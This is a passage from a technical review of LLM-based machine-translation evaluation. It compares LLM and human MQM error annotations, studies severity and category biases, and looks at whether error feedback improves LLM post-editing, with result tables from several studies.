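| Addition | 26 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Grammar | 18 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Awkward style | 19 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Punctuation | 28 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| Spelling | 14 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| Untranslated text | 12 | 0 | 21 | 10 |
| Major severity | 45 | 43 | 20 | 24 |
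| Minor severity | 33 | 17 | 27 | 19 |

The best LLMs agreed with people on mistranslations and major errors about as well as people agreed with each other, so an LLM's count of mistranslations is about as trustworthy as one annotator's. They hardly agreed with people on punctuation, so their counts of punctuation errors are nearly useless. A developer may not mind, because punctuation seldom matters much and other software can check it. The LLMs' weakness on untranslated text is more worrying, because these errors can leave a reader with a sentence in the wrong language.

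Two people who annotate the same text also agree on few grammar errors (18) or awkward phrases (19), so a developer who paid for human annotations would get an unreliable count of these too.

These F1 values don't distinguish between overlooking an error and finding it but giving it the wrong label. They also don't show whether an evaluator marks too many punctuation errors or too few. Developers can use the table to see which counts to distrust, but it doesn't give the separate precision and recall values they would need to correct those counts.

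Almaghout and colleagues also compared the number of errors marked per segment, which is closer to what a profile uses. On the web pages, most of the LLMs agreed with people on the number of major errors at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they did worse on minor errors. This is a problem for developers of good translation models, because the errors such models still make are mostly minor.

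The difficulty remains with fewer categories. Wang and colleagues, who used mainly the top-level MQM categories on Chinese–English, found that GPT-4o reached an F1 of 51 for accuracy errors but only 29 for fluency and 24 for style. LLaMA 3 got 10 for style. However, explaining each category in the prompt and adding examples raised GPT-4o's overall F1 for error types from 26 to 37.

### Which errors LLMs mark too often

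In the 2024 study of MQM-APE, the method that tests errors by correcting them, awkward style was over-represented among the errors that the eight LLMs marked. Lu and colleagues give the shares of several categories:

| Category | LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward style | 27% | 12% |
| Mistranslation | 20% | 44% |
| Omission | 12% | 4% |
| Grammar | 12% | 11% |
| Punctuation | 4% | 11% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the share of mistranslations among human annotations is 39%, which doesn't change the picture.)

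Lu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should concentrate more on mistranslations, but the smaller share of mistranslations among the LLMs' errors doesn't alone show that the LLMs marked too few. People marked 0.67 errors per segment and the LLMs about 1.7 on average, so by a rough calculation both marked around 0.3 mistranslations per segment, though they may not be the same ones. The LLMs added style errors, marking about 0.45 per segment against 0.08 for people. A profile in errors per segment would therefore have shown about the right number of mistranslations, while a profile in percentages would have made them look half as important as they were.

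The LLMs also differed widely from each other, although all eight used the same prompt on the same translations:

| Evaluator | Most frequent category | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Mistranslation (43%) | Grammar (40%) |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistranslation (46%) | Register (21%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Awkward style (29%) | Register (18%) |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Awkward style (37%) | Omission (26%) |
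| Tower 13B | Awkward style (52%) | Grammar (21%) |

A developer who used Llama 3 8B as the evaluator would have worked on grammar, while one who used Qwen1.5 72B would have worked on omissions. Averaging over more segments wouldn't have made the two error profiles more similar.

These models are old, and the translations were from 2022. An evaluator that labels a large share of the errors in current translations as style errors is not necessarily biased. In the ORBIT study, which included translations by Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, human experts put 57% of the errors they marked under fluency. As mistranslations become rarer, small faults in the writing will make up a larger share of a correct error profile.

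### Labels for errors that are already marked

In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) used a test called PromptCUE to check whether LLMs can classify errors without having to find them first. A span in the translation is already tagged, and the evaluator gives only its category and severity, so any mistake is in the labelling. Kim used GPT-4o with GEMBA-MQM's prompt on three sets of 1,000 Chinese–English segments from WMT 2023.

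The first set contained ten category labels in equal numbers, and as many major errors as minor ones. GPT-4o chose the right category for 28% of the segments and the right severity for 53%. It labelled 43% of the spans as mistranslations and 2% as untranslated text, although each category made up 10% of the set. It also labelled 64% of the spans as major. This newer model leaned heavily towards mistranslation, so the bias towards style that Lu and colleagues found isn't a general property of LLMs.

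The second set contained only mistranslations, and GPT-4o chose the right category for 77% of them. An evaluator that labels most errors as mistranslations will look accurate whenever most errors are mistranslations. Developers who check an evaluator on such a sample could easily trust its labels too much, and would then miss when their model's main problem became something other than mistranslation.

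The third set was half perfect translations and half translations that Kim had deliberately damaged. GPT-4o with GEMBA-MQM's prompt did not label any of the perfect translations as error-free, and it marked a major error in about half of them. Kim suspects this happened because the prompt doesn't list "no error" among the severities. The prompt also announces errors in tags, which may have encouraged the model to name one. The error profile of a very good translation model could therefore consist largely of invented errors.

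Kim's remedy, RUBRIC-MQM, replaces the choice between major and minor with a score from 0 to 100 for each span, based on a description of what the scores mean. The results, again with GPT-4o:

| | GEMBA-MQM | RUBRIC-MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Right category, balanced set | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Right severity, balanced set | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| Right severity, perfect and damaged translations | 49.9% | 67.4% |
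| Precision of "major" | 61.6% | 76.0% |
| Precision of "mistranslation" | 62.7% | 63.1% |

The new prompt made "major" a more reliable label and helped the model recognize perfect translations, though how much it helped is unclear. (Kim says the model recognized 11.6% of them, which is too few to fit an accuracy of 67.4%.) It did not improve the category labels. Kim also tried eight other variants of the prompt, with definitions, examples or other scales. The best got 30.3% of the categories right on the balanced set, and two got less than 14%. Kim concludes that prompting alone is unlikely to teach these models to tell error types apart.

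That conclusion is based on one LLM, one language pair and a demanding list of categories. The boundaries between MQM categories are also unclear. If a German translation has the wrong medical term, one annotator may call it a mistranslation and another a terminology error, but the gold label records only one of these opinions.

### How serious the errors are

Severity affects the total score more than category does, and early LLM evaluators were much too strict about severity. In the Chinese–English data of Wang and colleagues, people marked about one major error for every four minor ones. GPT-4 Turbo marked more major errors than minor ones, and GPT-4o marked two major errors for every three minor ones.

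The ORBIT study shows how current models compare when they all have the same prompt and the same two annotated examples. "Major" here includes critical errors, and the last column gives the share of an evaluator's major marks that overlapped an error the gold annotators also considered major:

| Evaluator | Errors per translation | Major errors per translation | Precision of major marks |
|---|---|---|---|
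| Third expert | 5.3 | 1.0 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 1.1 | 67% |
| Grok-4 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 marked six times as many major errors as the expert, and about six in seven of those it marked matched no major error in the gold annotations. With the usual weights, it would have taken an average of 36 points off each translation before any cap on the deduction, compared with 9 for the expert. Almost every translation would then seem very poor, and a profile of the translation model would show little else.

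The other models came much closer to the expert, but their counts still differed from each other by a factor of two. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 0.8 major errors per translation, while GPT-5.4 marked 1.6 in the same translations. If a developer switched from Claude to GPT-5.4 between two versions of a translation model, the new version could appear to make twice as many major errors even if its translations were identical.

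A correct total doesn't mean that the individual severities are right. GPT-4.1 marked nearly the same number of major errors as the expert, but almost four in ten of its major marks matched none of the expert's major errors. These unmatched marks happened to offset the major errors it missed or rated as minor. The total is good enough for a profile of these translations, but the two kinds of mistake might not balance on translations from another model.

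Popov and colleagues conclude from their stricter count of major errors that noticing an error and judging its seriousness are partly separate skills. They report that Claude gave a rating of 2 out of 5 or lower to about one in five of the major errors it found, and the human expert did so for about one in six.

A severity scale can also help control how many errors an evaluator marks. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each error from 1 to 5, then counted 4 and 5 as major, counted 3 as minor, and discarded the rest. This left 1.4 errors per segment, compared with 2.7 when all the low ratings were kept as minor errors. Human annotators had marked about 1.6. The correlation with human scores rose only from 0.49 to 0.50, so the cut-off improved the error counts more than the judgement of individual translations. The right cut-off also depends on how many errors the human annotators mark,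 and careful annotators would want to keep some of the errors that Wang and colleagues discarded.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure an evaluator's recall for a particular type of error by inserting such errors into good translations and counting how many it detects. Because they inserted the errors themselves, they know each one's true category and don't rely on annotators to find it. Span-ACES is a public test of this kind. Each item has a human translation, a good machine translation and a bad one with one deliberate error.

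The machine translations also contain accidental errors that nobody has marked, so an evaluator loses precision when it finds one. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a cleaner version. The researchers moved the deliberate error from the bad translation to the same place in the human one, and dropped items where this was ambiguous. Of the 1,407 items they kept, 1,155 have accuracy errors in 20 languages. The other 252 have fluency errors, all in German and all involving words that refer back to something, such as pronouns.

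With a prompt that included examples in several languages, the evaluators found these shares of the planted errors, if a mark could extend up to three tokens beyond the error on each side:

| Evaluator | Accuracy errors found | Fluency errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 67% |
| LLaMA-4 | 36% | 47% |

Two of the three evaluators found the fluency errors more easily than the accuracy errors, so their raw counts would exaggerate a translation model's fluency problems relative to its accuracy problems. For Mistral-Large, which category was easier to find depends on how the detection rates are calculated. When the researchers limited the influence of error types with many items, it found 65% of the accuracy errors and 70% of the fluency errors.

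The prompt also affected recall. With an earlier prompt based on GEMBA's, Mistral-Large found 82% of the fluency errors and 70% of the accuracy errors. Changing the prompt lowered its recall of fluency errors by 15 points and hardly affected its recall of accuracy errors. A developer who updates the prompt therefore has to measure recall again, or the profile may show an improvement in fluency that didn't happen.

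Planted errors test whether an evaluator finds the error, not whether it gives the right label. Each translation also has only one planted error and is otherwise good, whereas real errors come in clusters and may be subtler. Mistral-Large's recall of 71% on this test therefore doesn't mean that it finds 71% of the accuracy errors in ordinary machine translations. On natural translations in the same study, its F1 against a professional annotator was only 23, even with a fairly generous matching rule.

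### A diagnosis of translated exams

The same study applied error annotations to exam questions machine-translated from English, which researchers often use to test language models in other languages. If a model does worse in Danish, it may know less Danish, or the Danish questions may be faulty. For example, an English question about a car's shorter stopping distance became a Danish question about a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, the translation changed feet to metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

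The researchers took 651 translated questions from three well-known tests (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) that the company DeepL's system had translated, and had eight language models answer them in English and in translation. Four LLM evaluators and xCOMET marked the translation errors. A regression then estimated how much an error lowers the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = σ(a·T + b·S + c·E + adjustments)

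T is 1 if the evaluator marked at least one error in the translation, and S is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a problem in the English original. E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. The adjustments allow for differences between languages, tests and models, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability.

| Whose error annotations | Drop in accuracy, all questions | Drop, questions the model solved in English |
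|---|---|---|
| Four LLM evaluators | 5.6 to 7.5 points | 6.1 to 10.7 points |
| xCOMET | 4.6 points | 6.2 points |

According to GPT-5.2, 63% of the translated answers involved a question with at least one error, and such an error lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. This implies that translation errors lowered the models' overall accuracy by about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. Problems in the English originals had a smaller and less certain effect.

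The estimates agree surprisingly well given how much the evaluators differ. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 55 against the professional annotators, while GPT-4o-mini had 15 and LLaMA-4 had 13. Perhaps an evaluator can mark the wrong words and still tell a faulty question from a sound one. But all the evaluators may also mark more errors in long or complicated questions, which models would get wrong more often anyway. The regression accounts for difficulty only through the English answer, and the researchers acknowledge that other factors could affect the result.

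Some of the marked errors also originated in the source text. One English question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation reproduced the mistake. About 14% of Mistral-Large's marks were on passages with a problem in the original, compared with 6% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of the human annotators'. A developer who adds such marks to a translation model's profile will count errors in the source text as weaknesses of the model.

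The translation errors hardly mattered for a developer who only wants to know which language model is best. The researchers used the regression to predict each model's accuracy if no translation had any errors. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking stayed almost the same. The errors mattered more for anyone who wants to know how well a model can answer questions in Danish or Slovenian.

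The study does not show which types of error caused the harm. The regression only records whether a translation has any marked error, so a reversed meaning and a clumsy phrase count the same, and the researchers leave finer distinctions to future work. The stopping-distance and unit errors suggest that mistranslations matter most, but these examples were chosen to illustrate the problem. Measuring the effect of each type would require a separate variable for every category, and the results would then depend on the evaluators labeling errors correctly, whereas the existing analysis only requires them to notice that something is wrong.

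## Whether error annotations help correct a translation

An evaluator's error annotations might be too unreliable for counting errors but still help correct them, because a post-editor can check each one against the source before acting on it. If an LLM improves a translation after receiving a list of its errors, that doesn't show that the annotations helped, because LLMs often improve translations when simply asked to.

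### The comparison that would isolate the annotations

A conclusive test would give the same post-editor (here, an LLM that makes the corrections) the same translations several times and vary only the information that comes with them. For the medicine sentence, in which the doctor wrongly tells the patient to take the medicine, the conditions would be:

| Condition | What the post-editor gets, besides the source and the translation | What the result would show |
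|---|---|---|
| No feedback | A request for a second version | The effect of simply trying again |
| General request | "Improve this translation" | The effect of editing without a diagnosis |
| Score | "This translation scores 75 out of 100" | Whether knowing the quality is enough |
| Span alone | "There is an error at 'take'" | The value of the location |
| Full annotation | "There is a major mistranslation at 'take'" | The value of severity and category |
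| Human annotation | The same, from a professional | How much better annotations could help |
| Wrong annotation | "There is a major mistranslation at 'doctor'" | Whether the post-editor uses the content or just rewrites whatever is marked |

The value of the annotations is the difference between the post-editing results with a full annotation and those with only a general request to improve the translation. The difference between the corrected translation and the original is usually larger, because it includes changes the post-editor would have made without the annotations.

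The test set should include some translations without errors, since a post-editor in real use will get those too. If the post-editor is a better model than the original translator, it should also translate the source from scratch, to show how much of the gain comes from the better model. People, or at least a metric unrelated to the evaluator, should judge the results.

No study described here includes all of this, and none tried deliberately wrong annotations.

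### Llama 2 with human and automatic annotations

*Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) covered more of these conditions than any later study, though with models that are now obsolete. Ki and Carpuat had Llama 2 correct translations from WMT's 2022 competition, 1,000 for each of three language pairs. A human annotator had marked one error in each translation.

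The model received a general request, a score or a detailed annotation. The annotations came from WMT's annotators, xCOMET or InstructScore, an older Llama model trained to list errors. InstructScore was used only for Chinese–English. The table shows COMET scores out of 100 for the 7B version of Llama 2, with arrows from the score without examples in the prompt to the score with ten.

| Feedback | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian |
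|---|---|---|---|
| None (original translation) | 70 | 69 | 73 |
| General request | 71 → 73 | 78 → 79 | 77 → 79 |
| Score | 70 → 73 | 75 → 80 | 74 → 79 |
| Human annotation | 70 → 72 | 75 → 79 | 74 → 79 |
| InstructScore | 72 → 74 | – | – |
| xCOMET | 72 → 75 | 80 → 81 | 80 → 82 |

Post-editing raised the scores a lot, but human annotations were no more useful than a general request. Without examples in the prompt, they were less useful.

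xCOMET's annotations did best, which is surprising because they seldom agreed with the human ones. In samples of 200 translations per language pair, the two matched in only 24 to 42. But xCOMET and InstructScore had seen the human reference translation, and COMET compares the corrected translation with that same reference. Their marks therefore partly showed the model where its text differed from the one that COMET would compare it with. xCOMET is also closely related to COMET. The result may say more about the measurement than about the annotations.

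Ki and Carpuat also gave Llama 2 only one part of each annotation (the span, the category or the severity) on 200 translations per language pair. Severity alone, such as the information that a translation contained a major error, worked about as well as the full annotation, and often slightly better. This suggests that Llama 2 didn't really use the error's location, since otherwise it should have done worse without it.

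Training seemed to change this. When Ki and Carpuat trained the 7B model to correct translations using human annotations, it scored 76, 79 and 80 on the three language pairs, compared with 72, 74 and 74 when it was trained with general requests. They conclude that a model can learn to use detailed feedback.

The four- to six-point gap overstates the benefit, though, because training with general requests worked badly. The untrained model had reached 73, 79 and 79 with a general request and ten examples. Training on annotations improved on those scores by three points for Chinese–English, nothing for English–German and one point for English–Russian.

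Bilingual annotators then compared the trained model's corrections with the original translations. Three people judged each of 50 translations per language pair. They clearly favoured the corrections for Chinese–English and English–German. For English–Russian, about 40 of the 150 ratings favoured the original, and some annotators said the correction was more precise Russian but had lost some of the source's nuance. The annotators didn't see corrections made from a general request, so their ratings show that post-editing helped, but not that the error annotations did.

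### Literary translations corrected from a model's own annotations

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, using newer models and many more human judgements. Nine LLMs translated the literary texts from WMT's 2024 competition in seven language pairs, up to about 2,000 words at a time. Each model then revised its own translation in up to four rounds. Revision worked best when the model revised one segment at a time but could see the whole document.

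The two conditions that matter most here are a general request to improve the text and a method called evaluate-then-refine. In evaluate-then-refine, the model lists each error in a segment with its category, severity, wording and an explanation, then uses the list to revise the segment.

For four of the models, professional translators evaluated the results on the whole test set, more than a million words in all. They marked errors in the MQM style without knowing which system had produced which text. The table shows how far each method raised or lowered the resulting scores, which run up to 100:

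| Model | Overall, general request | Overall, own annotations | Accuracy, general request | Accuracy, own annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +8.4 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +3.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +5.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The general request did better overall with every model, although the difference was negligible for GPT-5.2. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend the general request. Most of the improvement was in style, terminology and fluency.

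The annotations did better on accuracy with every model, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The advantage is small, but accuracy is where one would expect a list of errors to help. Even so, three of the four models made their translations less accurate with either method. If the same happens outside literature, someone translating instructions for patients would do better to leave these three models' translations unrevised.

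The annotations in this study were probably poor. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors, while the study's automatic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an MQM-style prompt, found 643 in the same translations. Only 4% of DeepSeek's annotations matched one of the judge's in category, severity and span, and only 9% matched in category alone. The judge may be wrong too, but a model that tries to fix three times as many errors as another evaluator found will probably change many things that were fine. The study didn't test annotations from humans or a better evaluator, so it shows only that a model's own annotations didn't help much.

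Tan and colleagues also told the models to fix only accuracy errors, without listing any. According to the automatic judge, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 1.0 point, while the general request lowered it by 0.2. But the overall gain was smaller, at 2.3 points against 3.6 for the general request. A user who cares mainly about meaning may get some of the benefit of annotations by asking the model to fix only accuracy errors.

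In a smaller test, professional translators compared DeepSeek's first version with its revision after four rounds, in passages of 200 to 300 words:

| | Preferred the first version | No preference | Preferred the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.7% | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Fluency | 2.0% | 21.6% | 76.5% |
| Style and terminology | 4.9% | 29.4% | 65.7% |

The result for accuracy comes almost entirely from English–Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons in which translators had a preference. For English–German it won 14 of 27, which is no better than chance.

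### Short and long feedback

Perhaps the annotations were fine but the models had too much to read. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the feedback matters. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated 2,000 sentences from parliamentary records, 1,000 from English into German, Spanish and Chinese, and 1,000 from German into English, Spanish and Chinese. Each model evaluated its own translations and those of the other six.

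The evaluator scored a translation from 0 to 100. The original translator then received the score, along with any comments the evaluator had added, and could revise the translation or leave it unchanged. xCOMET judged the results without a reference:

| Condition | xCOMET score |
|---|---|
| Original translations | 83.5 |
| Revised with feedback, average of all evaluators | 82.1 |
| Revised with the model's own feedback | 81.4 |
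| Revised with feedback from the best other model | 83.3 |

Feedback made the translations worse on average. Even feedback from the best other model left them slightly worse, although Liu and colleagues picked that model for each translator and language pair after seeing the results. Two of the weaker translators, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, improved with a well-chosen evaluator, but the better translators' work had more room to get worse. Results also varied by language pair, from a gain of 3.3 points for German–Chinese to a loss of 5.0 for English–Spanish.

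When Liu and colleagues asked the translators for a second version of a sample of 2,700 translations without giving any feedback, the score rose by 0.4 points. The sample differs from the full data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that feedback helped more than asking for a second version without it.

In the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B rewrote each of 29,400 of the comments in a short and a long version. Both kept the evaluator's score, main criticism and recommendation. One comment was about a German sentence saying that heart disease kills more people than everything else combined, but the translation had "more than any other single factor". The short version identified the two wrong phrases, gave their correct meanings and recommended revising them. The long version also described what the translation had got right, justified the score and discussed how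 each phrase changed the emphasis.

Translations revised with short feedback scored 83.3, and those revised with long feedback scored 80.7. Short feedback led to higher scores in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair. It also led to better scores in a sample of 1,008 on MetricX-24, a separately trained metric from Google that uses a different scale. When Liu and colleagues asked the evaluators to write short or long comments themselves, short comments still led to higher scores, but by only 1.2 points.

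Comment length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because longer comments did no worse than shorter ones within either version. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may point the model to more things it could change. The rewriting itself also lowered scores. When GPT-OSS-20B rewrote comments but stayed close to the original wording, the translations scored 1.9 points lower than with the untouched comments.

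Short feedback resembles an error annotation, so the result suggests that a plain list of errors is a better format than a long discussion of them. We can't infer from it how well good annotations would work, because Liu and colleagues asked the evaluators only for a score, and the comments were whatever the models happened to add. The comments also didn't mark spans in the text, and no person judged the revisions. Translations revised with the short feedback scored 83.3, no higher than the originals' 83.5, so shortening the feedback limited the harm but brought no measurable benefit.

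### Amazon's diagnoses and where the gain came from

In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) report much larger improvements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated English product descriptions and similar Amazon shopping texts into six languages. Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors, and a second LLM corrected them.

They tried three prompts for the evaluator. The simplest was GEMBA-MQM's. The next added fuller definitions and an "edit contract" requiring the evaluator to suggest a specific fix for each error and the post-editor to change nothing else. The last also included similar sentences and their translations from the company's translation memory, a database of earlier translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the corrections. The table shows the change in COMET, which uses a reference translation, and in CometKiwi, which doesn't.

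| Evaluator's prompt | English–German, COMET | English–German, CometKiwi | English–Chinese, COMET | English–Chinese, CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| With definitions and edit contract | +0.18 | 0.00 | +1.10 | +0.07 |
| With similar translations as well | +3.54 | +1.84 | +3.04 | +1.59 |

For English–German, 3.36 points of the 3.54-point gain (95%) appeared only when the evaluator had the similar translations. For English–Chinese, the share was 64%. Without those translations, a diagnosis from one of the strongest models of late 2025 hardly helped. In a related test, Opus 4.5 used GEMBA-MQM's prompt to find and correct errors in a single step. It tried to correct 45% of the German segments, but COMET rose by only 0.12, so a lack of edits doesn't explain the small gain.

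The similar translations may have helped even without a diagnosis of the errors. They come from the same database as the reference translations, so they show Amazon's preferred wording, and COMET gives higher scores to translations that are closer to the reference. If Claude's translation used a different product name from the one in the database, it would lose points even if both names were correct. For a company that wants consistent terms, matching the database is a real improvement. But Wang and Wu didn't try giving the similar translations to the original translator, or to a post-editor with only a general request to improve the text. Either might have improved the translations about as much with less effort.

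CometKiwi also rose for German and Chinese, so the improvement there can't come only from matching the reference more closely. For Italian and Japanese, however, COMET rose by 3.7 and 3.8 points while CometKiwi fell by 1.7 and 1.0. The corrected texts were closer to Amazon's own translations but scored lower when compared with the source alone. CometKiwi may simply be unreliable on the company's terminology, and only people who know that terminology could tell whether this explains the drop.

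Part of the gain could also come from using better models than the original translator, and this effect can be very large. When Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 revise translations by the much weaker Qwen2.5 14B, a single general request raised the judge's score by 18.2 points, compared with 1.6 when DeepSeek revised its own translations. When Qwen revised DeepSeek's translations, the score fell by 9.8 points.

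In Amazon's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the plain diagnoses, so the strength of the post-editor can't be the main explanation. Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model than the original translator, gained 1.9 points for German and 3.3 for Chinese when it corrected translations using the fullest diagnoses, presumably because Opus 4.5 had already suggested the fixes. An evaluator that suggests a fix is retranslating part of the text, and the post-editor only has to insert the result.

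For English–French, with the same prompt and post-editor, COMET rose more when the stronger evaluator wrote the diagnoses, by 3.6 points with Opus 4.5 and 1.1 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. But CometKiwi rose more with Haiku's diagnoses, by 1.3 compared with 0.6 for Opus's. The study lacked a fair control in which Opus 4.5 translated the source from scratch with the similar translations at hand, so it can't show how much Opus's diagnoses add to its ability to translate.

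Wang and Wu attribute the success partly to having one model diagnose errors and another correct them, but the results for this are mixed. With the fullest prompt, COMET scores for German, Chinese and Spanish were higher when Sonnet 4.5 worked from Opus's diagnoses than when Opus did both jobs at once, but scores for French, Italian and Japanese were slightly lower.

### The WMT 2025 correction task

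WMT's 2025 correction task asked participants to correct translations with as few changes as possible. They all received the same 6,000 segments in six language pairs, all from English, and each segment came with error spans and an automatic score. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, this was the first year that most of the translations came from LLMs, which left less to correct.

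The main measure was the change in CometKiwi:

change = CometKiwi(source, corrected translation) − CometKiwi(source, original translation)

The organizers also divided this by the amount of editing, so that a system got more credit for achieving the same gain with fewer changes. These are the average changes, on a scale of 100:

| System | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI, first entry | Retranslates with one of six LLMs, chosen by the quality score | +2.0 |
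| Phrase, first entry | Improves fluency after reasoning about corrections; ignores the annotations | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (baseline) | Edits the translation using xCOMET's annotations | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (baseline) | Retranslates from scratch | 0.0 |
| Pacifico | Turns the annotations into explanations, then edits | −0.6 |
| Phrase, third entry | Corrects errors only; ignores the annotations | −0.6 |
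| Phrase, second entry | Improves fluency; ignores the annotations | −1.0 |
| SurreyPAI, second entry | Replaces the marked words with blanks and fills them in | −1.1 |

The winning system in effect rewrote the translations instead of correcting them. Judging by the reported figures, it made more than one edit per word of the original translation, compared with about one for every four words when Gemma used xCOMET's annotations. It had the best average in 157 of 160 batches of segments. The runner-up didn't use the annotations, and the system that came last was the one that followed them most literally.

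Blanking out the marked words makes the correction sensitive to annotation errors. If a correct word is marked, the system deletes it and has to predict it again from the context and the source. If the mark covers only part of an error, the system has to fit a new word into a phrase that is still wrong.

Seven of the eight systems improved the Icelandic translations, but only the winner improved the Japanese ones. The organizers note that weaker translations leave more room for improvement, a pattern also seen in earlier competitions.

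The task can't isolate the value of the annotations, because the teams used different models and prompts. The two Gemma baselines are the closest to a controlled comparison, and they tied. But neither edited the translation without annotations, so we don't know whether xCOMET's marks made Gemma's corrections better or worse. The organizers also compared the results with human reference translations using a trained metric called BLEURT, but no person judged the corrections. Only two systems brought the translations closer to the references on average, and both had retranslated the text.

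### How false marks and missed errors affect the result

When a post-editor acts on a correct mark, it may fix the error or fail to. When it acts on a false one, it may do no harm, for example by replacing a good phrase with another good phrase, or it may introduce a new error. The average number of errors removed per mark is therefore:

net gain per mark = p × f − (1 − p) × h

Here p is the evaluator's precision, f is the share of correctly marked errors that the post-editor fixes, and h is the share of false marks that lead the post-editor to introduce an error.

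Suppose f is 0.8 and h is 0.2, which are invented values because none of these studies measured them. At a precision of 0.46, which single-call ORBIT reached against careful experts' annotations, 100 marks would remove about 37 errors and introduce 11. At a precision of 0.12, which it had against WMT's English–Italian annotations, 100 marks would remove about 10 errors and introduce 18. Break-even is at a precision of 0.2. ORBIT's true precision for Italian is probably higher than 0.12, because the gold annotations were incomplete, but a less capable evaluator could easily fall below 0.2.

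The precision needed to break even also depends on severity. If the errors that the post-editor fixes are minor and those it introduces are major, with the usual weights of 1 and 5, the same post-editor needs a precision of about 0.56. No evaluator in the ORBIT study reached that. A post-editor that checks each mark against the source and ignores false ones has a lower h, so it breaks even at a lower precision. The missing test with deliberately wrong annotations would measure h directly.

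Missed errors do no new damage, but they limit how much post-editing can improve a translation. If an evaluator finds 60 of 100 errors and the post-editor fixes 80% of those, 52 remain. If the edit contract allows changes only at the marked places, the post-editor can't fix errors the evaluator missed elsewhere. In the medicine example, if the evaluator misses "take", the edited translation can be in flawless English and still give the wrong instruction. A reader might trust it more than the unedited translation, because the small mistakes that could have made them suspicious are gone.

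### Overcorrection

A post-editor with more freedom could fix errors that the evaluator missed, but it may also change text that was right, which researchers call overcorrection. Ki and Carpuat measured this on translations in which WMT's annotators had found no errors, using 200 per language pair. With a general request, the 7B version of Llama 2 lowered the COMET score from 88 to 84 for English–German and from 92 to 85 for English–Russian. The 13B version lost no more than a point on either pair. Some of the changes were probably harmless, because COMET can also penalize a good paraphrase for differing from the reference.

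Newer models still rewrite a lot. In the literary study, revising segment by segment typically changed 25% to 40% of the text. Tan and colleagues found that the words DeepSeek-V3 changed were no more likely than other words to be ones it had been uncertain about when translating, so it wasn't selectively repairing weak spots. Its uncertainty predicted its edits with a score of 0.503 on the measure that Alamr and colleagues used to test agreement between models, where random guessing scores 0.50.

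They also used the model's own probabilities to see what the revisions achieved. For a source text x and a translation y with |y| tokens, they computed two averages:

s(y) = (1/|y|) × log p(y)

s(y | x) = (1/|y|) × log p(y | x)

The value s(y) is higher if the model rates y as a likely text in the target language, and s(y | x) is higher if it rates y as a likely translation of x. After four rounds of segment-by-segment revision, s(y) had risen by 0.057 and s(y | x) had fallen by 0.175. By the model's estimate, the revised text was more natural but less likely as a translation of its source. This fits the human evaluation, in which style improved but accuracy mostly didn't.

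Whether such rewriting counts as overcorrection depends on the text. The translators who compared the literary passages clearly liked the result, but a lawyer whose client has already approved a contract's wording would not want a quarter of it changed to fix one verb.

Repeated correction adds to the risk. Liu and colleagues gave three of their translators a second round of feedback in two language pairs, and the average score fell from 82.0 to 78.8. At Amazon, a second post-editor lowered the English–German COMET score with five of seven models, left it unchanged with one, and raised it by 0.14 when Sonnet 4.5 revised its own work. According to the automatic judge, the literary translations often improved again in the second round but gained little after that.

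### Judging corrections with a related metric

Most of these results come from automatic metrics, which can be misleading if the metric and the evaluator have the same faults. For example, if both wrongly treat a correct medical term as a mistake, the evaluator marks it, the post-editor replaces it with a more common but wrong word, and the metric score improves.

The literary study shows how far a metric's verdict can be from people's. Its automatic judge lists errors in the MQM style, much as the models did when they diagnosed their own translations:

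| Model | Judge, general request | Judge, own annotations | People, general request | People, own annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.6 | +3.5 | +7.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.6 | +3.5 | +4.4 | +3.3 |

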